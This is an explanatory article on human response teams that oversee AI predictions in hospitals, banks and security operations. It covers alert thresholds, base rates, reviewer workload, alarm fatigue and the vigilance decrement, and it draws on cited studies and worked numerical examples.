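# Human response teams for AI decisions in medicine, finance and cybersecurity, and how operators detect sudden anomalies

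## What a human response team does with an AI prediction

Hospitals, banks, trading firms and security departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to find the few patients, payments, orders or log-ins that need attention among thousands. The software produces a prediction, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate in the next few hours, and people decide what to do. A human response team is the group that receives an AI system's predictions or alerts, judges them, and acts or intervenes. An operator is any member of that team who is currently monitoring or checking, such as a nurse, trader, fraud reviewer or security analyst.

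Researchers and lawmakers usually call this arrangement "human oversight". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence its operation or effects. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, but an amending regulation postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

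### One alert, from prediction to feedback

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2.40 in the morning an infection begins to raise his pulse and breathing rate. Software recalculates every patient's risk from the vital signs and blood results in the hospital record, and at 3.10 his score crosses the alert threshold. The night nurse has eleven other patients and is helping one to the bathroom. She sees the alert at 3.19, goes to his bed, repeats the measurements and finds him confused. By 3.29 she has decided to call the doctor, who arrives at 3.50 and starts treatment at 4.05. The next day a colleague records whether the alert was correct.

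Each step can fail. If nobody has entered the man's vital signs since eleven o'clock, the software computes a reassuring score from old numbers. A high alert threshold delays or suppresses the message, and a low one sends the nurse alerts all night. An alert also needs a purpose. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, calls "predicts deterioration" too vague a description of a tool and recommends naming the action that should follow: a reassessment at the bedside, a call to a senior colleague, more tests or a transfer. If no one on the ward can name that action, the tool is not ready for use.

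*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the human part of the chain as a control loop. People monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention change what they monitor next. According to the paper, monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available and that the operator detects them and interprets them correctly. On the ward, a dead spot in the wireless network makes the signs unavailable, and a phone full of trivial messages makes it harder for the nurse to notice them. The nurse misinterprets them if she or he takes the man's confusion for an after-effect of the anaesthetic.

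To intervene, a team needs someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A nurse who understands the situation cannot start a treatment that hospital rules reserve for doctors, and the only doctor may be in the operating theatre.

Feedback is the easiest stage for teams to neglect. It is also difficult, because if treatment works and the patient recovers, his record may look like that of a patient who never needed the alert. Industrial operators can sometimes avoid this problem. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a plant operator who receives an AI warning of a failing pump, keeps a spare ready, and waits to see whether the prediction comes true. She learns something about the AI's reliability at little risk. A nurse cannot test a prediction this way on a patient, so hospital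 staff learn less from each alert than plant operators do.

### Events in the world and AI malfunctions

Two kinds of anomaly can occur in this story. An event is a sudden anomaly in what the AI monitors, such as the infection, a runaway trading order or an intruder in a network. A malfunction is an anomaly in the AI itself, whose outputs become wrong more often than before. The man's infection is an event whether or not the software flags it. Suppose a software update stops blood results from reaching the program, so every score on the ward comes out too low. This is a malfunction even if all the patients are well that night.

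For a single case, the combination of event and alert determines which mistakes are open to the operator:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Correct alert. The team can still lose the patient by ignoring it or responding late. | Missed event. An operator who fails to act because no alert came makes an omission error. |
| No event | False alarm. An operator who acts on it makes a commission error. | Correct silence. Nothing needs doing. |

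Both errors are common even with an AI that helps on average. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 12% of cases. The people reading the scans followed the AI 70% of the time when it had missed a finding, and about three-quarters of the time when it had flagged a finding that was not there (for the latter, the study's figures for following and not following add up to slightly more than 100%). The assistance still raised the readers' overall score on a standard measure of accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0%.

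One missed event does not prove a malfunction, because an AI that is working properly also makes mistakes at its usual rate. A malfunction raises that rate, moving cases from the correct cells of the table into the wrong ones, but an operator who sees one patient at a time may be unable to detect the change. If the malfunction stops the AI from sending alerts, the operator sees the same thing as on a night with no events.

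The team also cannot count on the system to warn them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says it is false to assume that automated systems will hand control to a person when they cannot handle a case. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to hand over control.

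Routine performance figures can miss the change too. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration decayed earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. Calibration is how closely the predicted risk matches the real one. In a well-calibrated model, about a fifth of patients with a score of 20% go on to deteriorate. A hospital that checks only discrimination will think the model is working well, even as its fixed alert threshold comes to correspond to a different real risk. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly notes that clinicians can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, but that routine use did not reveal a decay in calibration across a whole group of patients.

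The two anomalies therefore need different observers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone tracks the outputs over many patients and has the model retrained if they drift. Radiologists still contribute to systemic oversight, because one who notices and reports several odd outputs in a shift may provide the earliest sign of a problem.

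### Approving each decision and supervising a stream

Teams also differ in the role a person plays in each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead classify the role by whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if the output would not take effect, and a switch if the process would run anyway but the person can redirect it.

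If a gatekeeper is distracted, the process stops and somebody complains, but under a distracted supervisor it continues and the error goes through. The same person can hold both positions. On the hypothetical ward, the nurse and the doctor are gatekeepers for treatment, which cannot begin without them. They are supervisors of the alerts, which appear or fail to appear without them, so they can only correct errors.

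Gates can also fail when people approve without judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask the user's permission along the way. Users who must approve many prompts develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Having users supervise instead removes the prompts, but people who only watch lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on) and are then poorly prepared to step in. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a clerk who must click "approve" on every case. That seems right, provided the supervisor has time to intervene.

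### The time budget

Oversight in real time works only if the whole response takes less time than the harm. Written out:

*time to alert + time to notice + time to check and decide + time to act < time from the start of the event to serious harm*

In the invented case the infection began to show at 2.40. Suppose that without treatment the man would go into shock at 4.30, 110 minutes later. The software took 30 minutes, noticing the alert took 9, checking and deciding took 10, and the doctor's arrival and the treatment took 36. That adds up to 85 minutes, which left 25 to spare. If the nurse had spent another half hour with a different patient, the team would have run out of time even with every later step done correctly. A hospital can compare a quicker doctor, an earlier alert and a second nurse by how many minutes each saves.

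Some automated actions happen too quickly for any person to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before a driver could correct it. People can control it only beforehand, by setting the sensitivity or the distance at which the brakes engage. Sterz and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which an override is available for a split second, so the operator formally has the power to intervene but cannot press the button in time.

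The calculation is different for an AI malfunction, because harm accumulates with every wrong output until somebody notices. If a system makes 200 predictions an hour and a fault raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to 10%, it makes 16 extra errors an hour. A team that takes six hours to notice lets through 96 extra errors, and that number grows in proportion to both the volume of predictions and the delay.

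### Four conditions of effective oversight

Time is only one of the requirements for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the overseer's ability to change the system or its effects. It was missing in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

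Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. An operator with a few seconds to react to a warning may have a working stop button but not know whether to press it.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. They treat this as a failure of the job's design. The same point applies to automation complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants.

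Finally, fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Malice is the obvious failure, but a milder one is probably more common. Operators may let a suspect output stand if they must file a report after every override and doubt that they could justify the override.

In this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility. A nurse whose phone never received the alert could not have prevented the harm, so it would be wrong to blame her. Gaube and colleagues warn against organisations giving people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, since that varies between a factory robot and an admissions office. They are more useful for finding faults than for deciding whether a team passes or fails.

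### Two standards of success

Two standards are in use for judging whether a team's results justify having it. The stricter one requires the person with the AI to do better than the AI alone, since otherwise the organisation could use the AI without paying the person. The weaker one requires only that the person with the AI do no worse than the person alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses two closely related terms, "human augmentation" for when the combination beats the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for when it beats both the person and the AI.

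In experiments, people with AI outperform people alone far more often than they outperform the better of the two. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts the result on a particular ward or trading floor.

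*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult written cases and counted how often the correct diagnosis was among their top three. Doctors without AI scored 37.2%, doctors who saw the AI's suggestions 57.5%, and the AI alone 77.1%. The assisted doctors did about 20 points better than the unassisted doctors, but almost 20 points worse than the AI alone. Most of that shortfall came from doctors not taking correct advice. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them.

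Where people are better than the AI, a team can beat the AI and still do worse than people working unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI and human raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so a team that scored 65% would beat the AI but do worse than the unaided raters. This could plausibly happen, because raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much. The researchers did better than both the AI alone and the unaided raters by dividing the work. They accepted the AI's answer where its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people who saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

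A faulty AI can make a team less accurate than people working without it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. An AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The drop is an example of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence justifies.

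Whether a team outperforms both the AI alone and the humans alone can also depend on the measure. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children with suspected intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one stretch of intestine slides into the next. With AI help, they wrongly flagged 7% of the healthy children, against about 18% for the AI alone and 23% for the radiologists alone. But they detected 47.6% of the real cases, while the AI alone detected 81.7%. Detection should weigh more than false alarms here because the condition needs prompt treatment.

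Both standards are also averages, which can hide the failures a response team exists to catch. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases on ordinary days and 50% on the one day in a hundred when it malfunctions. A team that raises accuracy to 96% on ordinary days but follows the AI during every malfunction scores about 95.5% overall, against 94.6% for the AI alone. If a person alone would score 85%, the team meets both standards without catching any malfunctions.

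## How alert thresholds, base rates and staffing set a team's workload

Unlike the nurse in the invented case, who had a single alert, most teams handle many. The number depends on how well the software separates events from harmless cases, where the organisation sets the alert threshold, and how rare the events are. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, connects these three factors. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox developed it for electronic signals in 1954, and psychologists later applied it to people.

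### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory using eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. The two distributions overlap between 10 and 40, so pressure alone cannot settle the diagnosis in that range. A clinic has to choose a cut-off, called the criterion, and treat every eye at or above it as suspect. If the criterion is 30, healthy eyes at 30 or above are false alarms, and diseased eyes below 30 are misses.

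The sensitivity index, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. The calculation usually treats both humps as normal curves of the same width. At a d′ of 0, the humps coincide and the evidence can't distinguish events from harmless cases. At a d′ of 2, a criterion halfway between the averages flags 84% of events and 16% of harmless cases. d′ differs from sensitivity, the share of real events that the system flags, because sensitivity also changes with the criterion.

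Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they flag 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95% and 50%.

### Where to put the criterion

The best criterion depends on what each error costs and on the base rate *p*, the share of all cases that are events. Staying silent does harm only if the case is an event, and an alert does harm only if the case is harmless. An alert is therefore worth raising on evidence *x* when

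*P(event given x) × cost of a miss > P(no event given x) × cost of a false alarm*

Bayes' rule splits the odds of an event into two factors. The first is the odds before anyone looks at the evidence, *p*/(1 − *p*). The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is in an event than in a harmless case. On the graph, it is the height of one hump divided by the height of the other. Rearranging the inequality puts the best criterion at the point where

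*likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]*

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with a more general formula that also counts the benefits of the two correct outcomes. It reduces to this one when those benefits are zero.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, that the software has a d′ of 2, and that the hospital considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio of (0.98/0.02) × (1/20), or 2.45, which puts the criterion 1.45 standard deviations above the average for patients who will not deteriorate. The software then flags 14 of the 20 deteriorating patients and 72 of the 980 others. If the hospital considers a miss 100 times as bad, the ratio falls to 0.49, and the software flags four more deteriorating patients, for a total of 18, and 183 more of the others, for a total of 255.

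Better software reduces the trade-off between missed patients and false alarms. With a d′ of 1 and a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best alert threshold catches only 7 of the 20 patients and still produces 80 false alarms.

The rule is simpler for software that outputs a well-calibrated risk, because that number already includes the base rate. The hospital should raise an alert whenever the risk exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. In the first example this is 1/21, or 4.8%.

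Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) stress in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that no criterion is best for every purpose. A hospital that wanted the highest percentage of correct decisions would in effect treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. With a d′ of 2, its software would raise only one or two false alarms but catch about 3 of the 20 patients.

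People who set alert thresholds by hand tend to adjust them too little for the penalty each type of error carries. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated quality check and choose the threshold at which a warning flagged a product as faulty. When the researchers changed which error carried the larger penalty, the best threshold moved by 1.7 units on their scale, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. The students adjusted much better to the share of faulty products if the screen showed how likely each signal was to be right at a given threshold. Students who saw these figures lost an average of 8.7 points per product, against 11.8 for those who didn't. A hospital committee choosing a threshold could reasonably ask for the same display, and for the number of patients each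 setting would miss.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The share of alerts that are real is the positive predictive value (PPV). By Bayes' rule,

*PPV = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]*

The formula divides real alerts by all alerts. Suppose a company's network logs 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10 malicious actions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of harmless actions correctly.

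People who neglect the base rate expect a much higher figure, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer security. His journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Sensitivity matters far less, since cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers the 66% only to about 58%. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers log more activity and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast.

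Actions that raise no alert, by contrast, are almost always harmless. In the company example, only one of the 998,991 such actions is malicious. This is due more to the rarity of attacks than to the quality of the detector. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of actions correctly but miss every attack.

Hospital events are more common than intrusions, but the same arithmetic applies. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care. The model discriminated well, ranking a patient who would arrest above one who would not about 88% of the time, but its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all thresholds, was only 0.104. The paper also cites a review of six studies in which staff had to evaluate 4.9 alerts to find one real deterioration with statistical models and 7.1 with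 traditional scores, equivalent to PPVs of about 20% and 14%.

### From alerts to reviewers

A team's workload is the number of alerts multiplied by the time each review takes. At ten minutes per review, the company's 1,009 daily alerts take 168 hours, which requires seven analysts on duty around the clock. That is almost 19 hours of reviewing for each real alert. In the first hospital example, 86 alerts take about 14 hours to review and 14 of them are real, so the team spends about an hour per real alert.

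Seven analysts would be enough only if the alerts arrived evenly and every review took the same time. When they do not, a queue forms. Consider one reviewer who takes ten minutes on average, with alerts arriving at random moments. Call the share of time the reviewer is busy the occupation, *r*. Over a long period, the number of alerts in hand must rise from any level to the next as often as it falls back. It follows that having one more alert in hand is always *r* times as probable (if review times vary randomly in the standard way, the exponential distribution). The average number in hand is then *r*/(1 − *r*), and a new alert waits for all of them:

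*average wait = review time × r / (1 − r)*

| Occupation | Alerts per hour | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 5.7 | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 5.94 | 16.5 hours |

About one extra alert every three hours is enough to take a reviewer from being busy 90% of the time to 95%, but it more than doubles the time alerts wait. Alerts arrive in random clumps, and a reviewer can work through a clump only in time that would otherwise be idle. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has half as much idle time as one who is busy 90% of the time.

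This wait takes up part of the time available for the whole response. The ward in the invented case had 25 minutes to spare. With a single reviewer like this one, the average wait would have reached 25 minutes once the reviewer was about 71% occupied. If two reviewers share one list of alerts and are each 90% occupied, the average wait falls from 90 minutes to 43.

The calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently, but in a crisis they don't. An intruder moving through a network can set off alerts on dozens of machines, and a market shock can trigger warnings on many accounts. Suppose two reviewers can together handle 12 alerts an hour and normally receive 9. If an attack produces 60 alerts in half an hour, they clear 6 in that time and 54 remain. Working in order of arrival, they reach the last of these four and a half hours later. Because 9 new alerts still arrive each hour, the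 backlog shrinks by only 3 an hour and takes 18 hours to clear. If one reviewer leaves the queue to contain the attack, the other handles 6 an hour while 9 arrive, and the backlog grows.

An attacker can deliberately cause such a burst to hide the real attack among distractions. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. An AI malfunction can also cause a burst. If a fault raised the company's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, its analysts would face about 5,000 alerts a day without any increase in attacks. They could not tell from the length of the queue alone whether an attacker or a fault had caused it.

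### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

These calculations assume that a reviewer treats the nine-hundredth alert as carefully as the first. That is unlikely because of alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many false or unimportant alerts. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets and others in which people responded to alerts more slowly and less often when the PPV was low. Botzer and colleagues found a milder effect in their own experiment. The students had no information about a product except the signal, so their best policy was always to follow it. They did so more than 90% of the time overall, but obeyed "faulty" warnings less often when 15% of products were faulty than when 85% were.

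Designers add to the problem by setting thresholds low to miss as few emergencies as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links this "fail-safe approach" to the large number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces. It cites studies in which frequent false alarms reduced operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond.

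There is less evidence from security teams. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detection systems often have "false alarm rates" above 95%, apparently meaning that fewer than 5% of alerts are real. It also notes that researchers have published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance. Axelsson had to rely on studies of power stations, mills and ships when he concluded that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. That is an extrapolation, so 50% is not a known limit.

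Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. When only 9 of 1,009 alerts are real, investigating one is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes ten minutes, a miss must be worse than losing about 18 hours of an analyst's time, and a successful intrusion easily can be. Analysts should therefore investigate every alert if they have the 168 hours this takes, but a team with 80 hours must leave about half unread.

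Telling operators the PPV may help. Papastavrou and Lehto, whom Botzer and colleagues cite, argued that operators who know the PPV will not take frequent false alarms as a sign that the system is broken. But in another experiment that Botzer and colleagues cite, people who knew the PPV were less likely to respond to every alarm.

Researchers distinguish operators' compliance with an alert system, which is acting when an alert sounds, from their reliance on it, which is carrying on with other work when there is no alert. False alarms mainly weaken compliance. Misses mainly weaken reliance, because operators who have seen the system miss an event start checking the raw data themselves. This takes time but gives them a chance of catching the next miss.

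Driving experiments support part of this account. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* first tested warnings that sometimes missed hazards, then warnings that also gave false alarms. In the second experiment, drivers ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. Some earlier simulator studies found that compliance fell as false alarms increased, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found that drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A system that gives fewer alarms can thus leave a team more exposed to its misses.

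A correct alert can have the same effect as a false one if it comes too early. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) examined alerts from NEWS2, a vital-signs score used in hospitals across England. Among alerts that preceded a deterioration, only 43% came within 24 hours of it, and 29% came more than 84 hours before. A nurse who responds to an alert three and a half days before the patient deteriorates may well find nothing new and count the alert as false.

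### What each remedy misses

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the threshold. Joshi and colleagues tested NEWS2 and their own statistical model on 2,625 patients at a hospital in Wigan, 86 of whom deteriorated:

| Alert rule | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |
| NEWS2 of 8 or more | 27% | 19% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% |
| New model, amber alert | 20% | 45% |
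| New model, red alert | 14% | 60% |

Raising the NEWS2 threshold from 7 to 9 loses more than half of the detections and raises PPV only modestly. The amber alert has about the same sensitivity as NEWS2 at 9 and almost twice the PPV, so the new model is better at identifying patients who will deteriorate. But the red alert misses 86% of deteriorations, so Joshi and colleagues suggest using their model alongside NEWS2. That preserves sensitivity, but it reduces the workload only if staff are allowed to respond less urgently to patients whom only NEWS2 flags.

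The red alert's PPV also fell, from 60% to 39%, when the researchers extended the evaluation to September 2025. They describe performance as consistent, and the model still outperformed NEWS2. But the share of patients who deteriorated fell only from 3.3% to 2.8%, which by Bayes' rule would lower the PPV to about 56%, so something else must explain most of the drop.

Security teams often keep a noisy rule and add exclusions, which stop it from raising alerts in specified circumstances. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when its rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest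 that exclusions persist because somebody has to deal with the noise when it appears, but nobody has the job of checking later whether the exclusion is still needed.

By choosing a suitable file name, an attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions that specify a file path. The study examined the text of rules, not live networks, so it did not measure how many attacks went unnoticed as a result.

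Ranking leaves the alert threshold unchanged and has reviewers start with the highest scores. It works well in a burst of alerts, when order of arrival is a poor guide to importance. However, if a team can read only 500 of 1,009 alerts, the score of the 500th is in effect a second threshold, which rises as the queue grows. Real events with low scores therefore go unread on the busiest days. Ranking by probability alone can also put a likely but trivial case above a less likely one that could kill a patient within the hour.

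Grouping combines related alerts into one case, and how much work it saves depends on where the false alarms come from. Suppose the company's million actions are spread evenly over 10,000 computers. If its 1,000 false alarms fall at random, they affect about 950 computers, and grouping by computer saves almost no work. If they all come from 20 badly configured machines, analysts have 20 cases to read instead of 1,000. But an analyst could miss a real intrusion on one of those 20 machines because its alert would be added to a case already judged harmless.

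A team can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting suits slow intrusions better than runaway trading orders, which can do their damage before a second signal arrives.

A first-line filter, either a junior analyst or another program, screens alerts before specialists see them. Suppose junior analysts spend two minutes on each of the 1,009 alerts and pass on 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The specialists then receive about 109 alerts, of which 8 or 9 are real. Total work falls from 168 hours to 52, but overall sensitivity also falls, from 90% to 85.5%.

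The loss may be larger in practice. Fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts the juniors see are real, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A filter program that uses the same evidence as the detector is also likely to reject the real attacks that the detector barely flagged.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Swets and colleagues describe a test in which six general radiologists judged whether breast abnormalities were malignant, first unaided and months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. Their discrimination score rose from 0.81 to 0.87, matching the score of specialists who used the checklist on a different set of cases. To get the computed probability, the radiologists had to rate every feature on the list for each case, and a typical list has about a dozen. A team that adopts such an aid should include the time for these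 ratings in its review time.

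## Why people miss rare failures when they watch an automated system

When the AI misses an event, there is no alert to show the operator where to look. The operator can catch the event only by checking patients, payments or network traffic that the software has passed as normal. People are bad at this. They miss more the longer they watch, and more still when the events are rare. If the machine has been doing the job well and other work is waiting, they may hardly check at all.

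### Mackworth's clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying this problem during the Second World War. Noyes recounts that he had noticed radar operators on eight-hour shifts missing many targets after a fairly short time. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly.

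Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. It can begin much sooner than it did in Mackworth's experiment. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which images appear one after another, most for 0.8 seconds, and the watcher must report the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection starts to drop within three minutes. People also become slower to respond to the targets they do detect, so a long watch leaves a team less time to act even when nobody misses anything.

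Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A ward manager who tells night staff to concentrate harder after they miss a patient's deterioration is relying on a measure that failed in the first experiments on the subject.

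### Depleted attention, wandering minds and a stricter criterion

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Some attribute it to overload. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* explains that watching for a faint, unpredictable signal is stressful and demanding. Researchers who favor the overload explanation think this effort uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them.

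Other theories hold that watchers still have the same mental resources but stop applying them to the task. Little happens on the screen, so their attention drifts to dinner or tomorrow's shift. Some psychologists emphasize monotony and others a failure to keep the goal in mind, but both expect periods when the person looks at the screen without processing what it shows.

A third explanation is that people may begin a watch expecting too many targets, then demand stronger evidence before reporting one as they learn how rare targets are. Signal detection theory describes this as a shift in criterion, and it can happen without any loss of attention. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies in which watchers at first reported more targets than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also cites work in which people become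 more cautious in order to avoid errors.

The detection rate alone doesn't show whether an operator has become more reluctant to report events (a higher criterion) or worse at telling them from harmless cases (a lower d′). An operator with a d′ of 2.5 who reports anything more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average harmless case detects 84% of events and wrongly reports 6.7% of harmless cases. If she raises her criterion to 2, detection falls to 69% and false alarms fall to 2.3%. If her criterion stays at 1.5 and her d′ falls to 2, detection also falls to 69%, but false alarms stay at 6.7%. In the first case, she can still tell events from harmless cases as well as before, so a change in instructions or incentives might restore her detection rate. In the second, she probably needs a rest.

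### How much of the decrement is a loss of sensitivity

The first two teams to publish on this question, both in 1963, reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more cautious about reporting signals but no less able to detect them. Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock hand that briefly paused, found a fall in d′, a measure of the ability to tell signals from noise.

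Raja Parasuraman partly reconciled these findings in 1979. He had people listen either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the others. The second task is harder to sustain because the listener has to remember the normal loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the second task, and only when the sounds came at 30 a minute rather than 15. Detection fell in all conditions, almost certainly because listeners became more cautious.

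A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies suggested that the decline in sensitivity was more widespread. The average effect size was 0.71, and sensitivity declined in slow tasks as well as fast ones.

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. Observers in most vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their detections fall, but their false alarms cannot fall below zero. Suppose an observer detects 84% of targets at the start and 69% at the end, with no false alarms in either period. The standard calculation replaces each zero with the same small false alarm rate, so d′ drops by 0.5 even if the observer has only become more cautious.

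Researchers tested the idea by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Across all words, sensitivity seemed to decline. When the researchers compared only the four-legged animals with the tempting alternatives, the decline disappeared, but people still became more cautious.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected in a reply, *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, that this experiment was unsuited to measuring changes in sensitivity and that its analysis misdescribed how such changes appear. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team left out large parts of the earlier literature.

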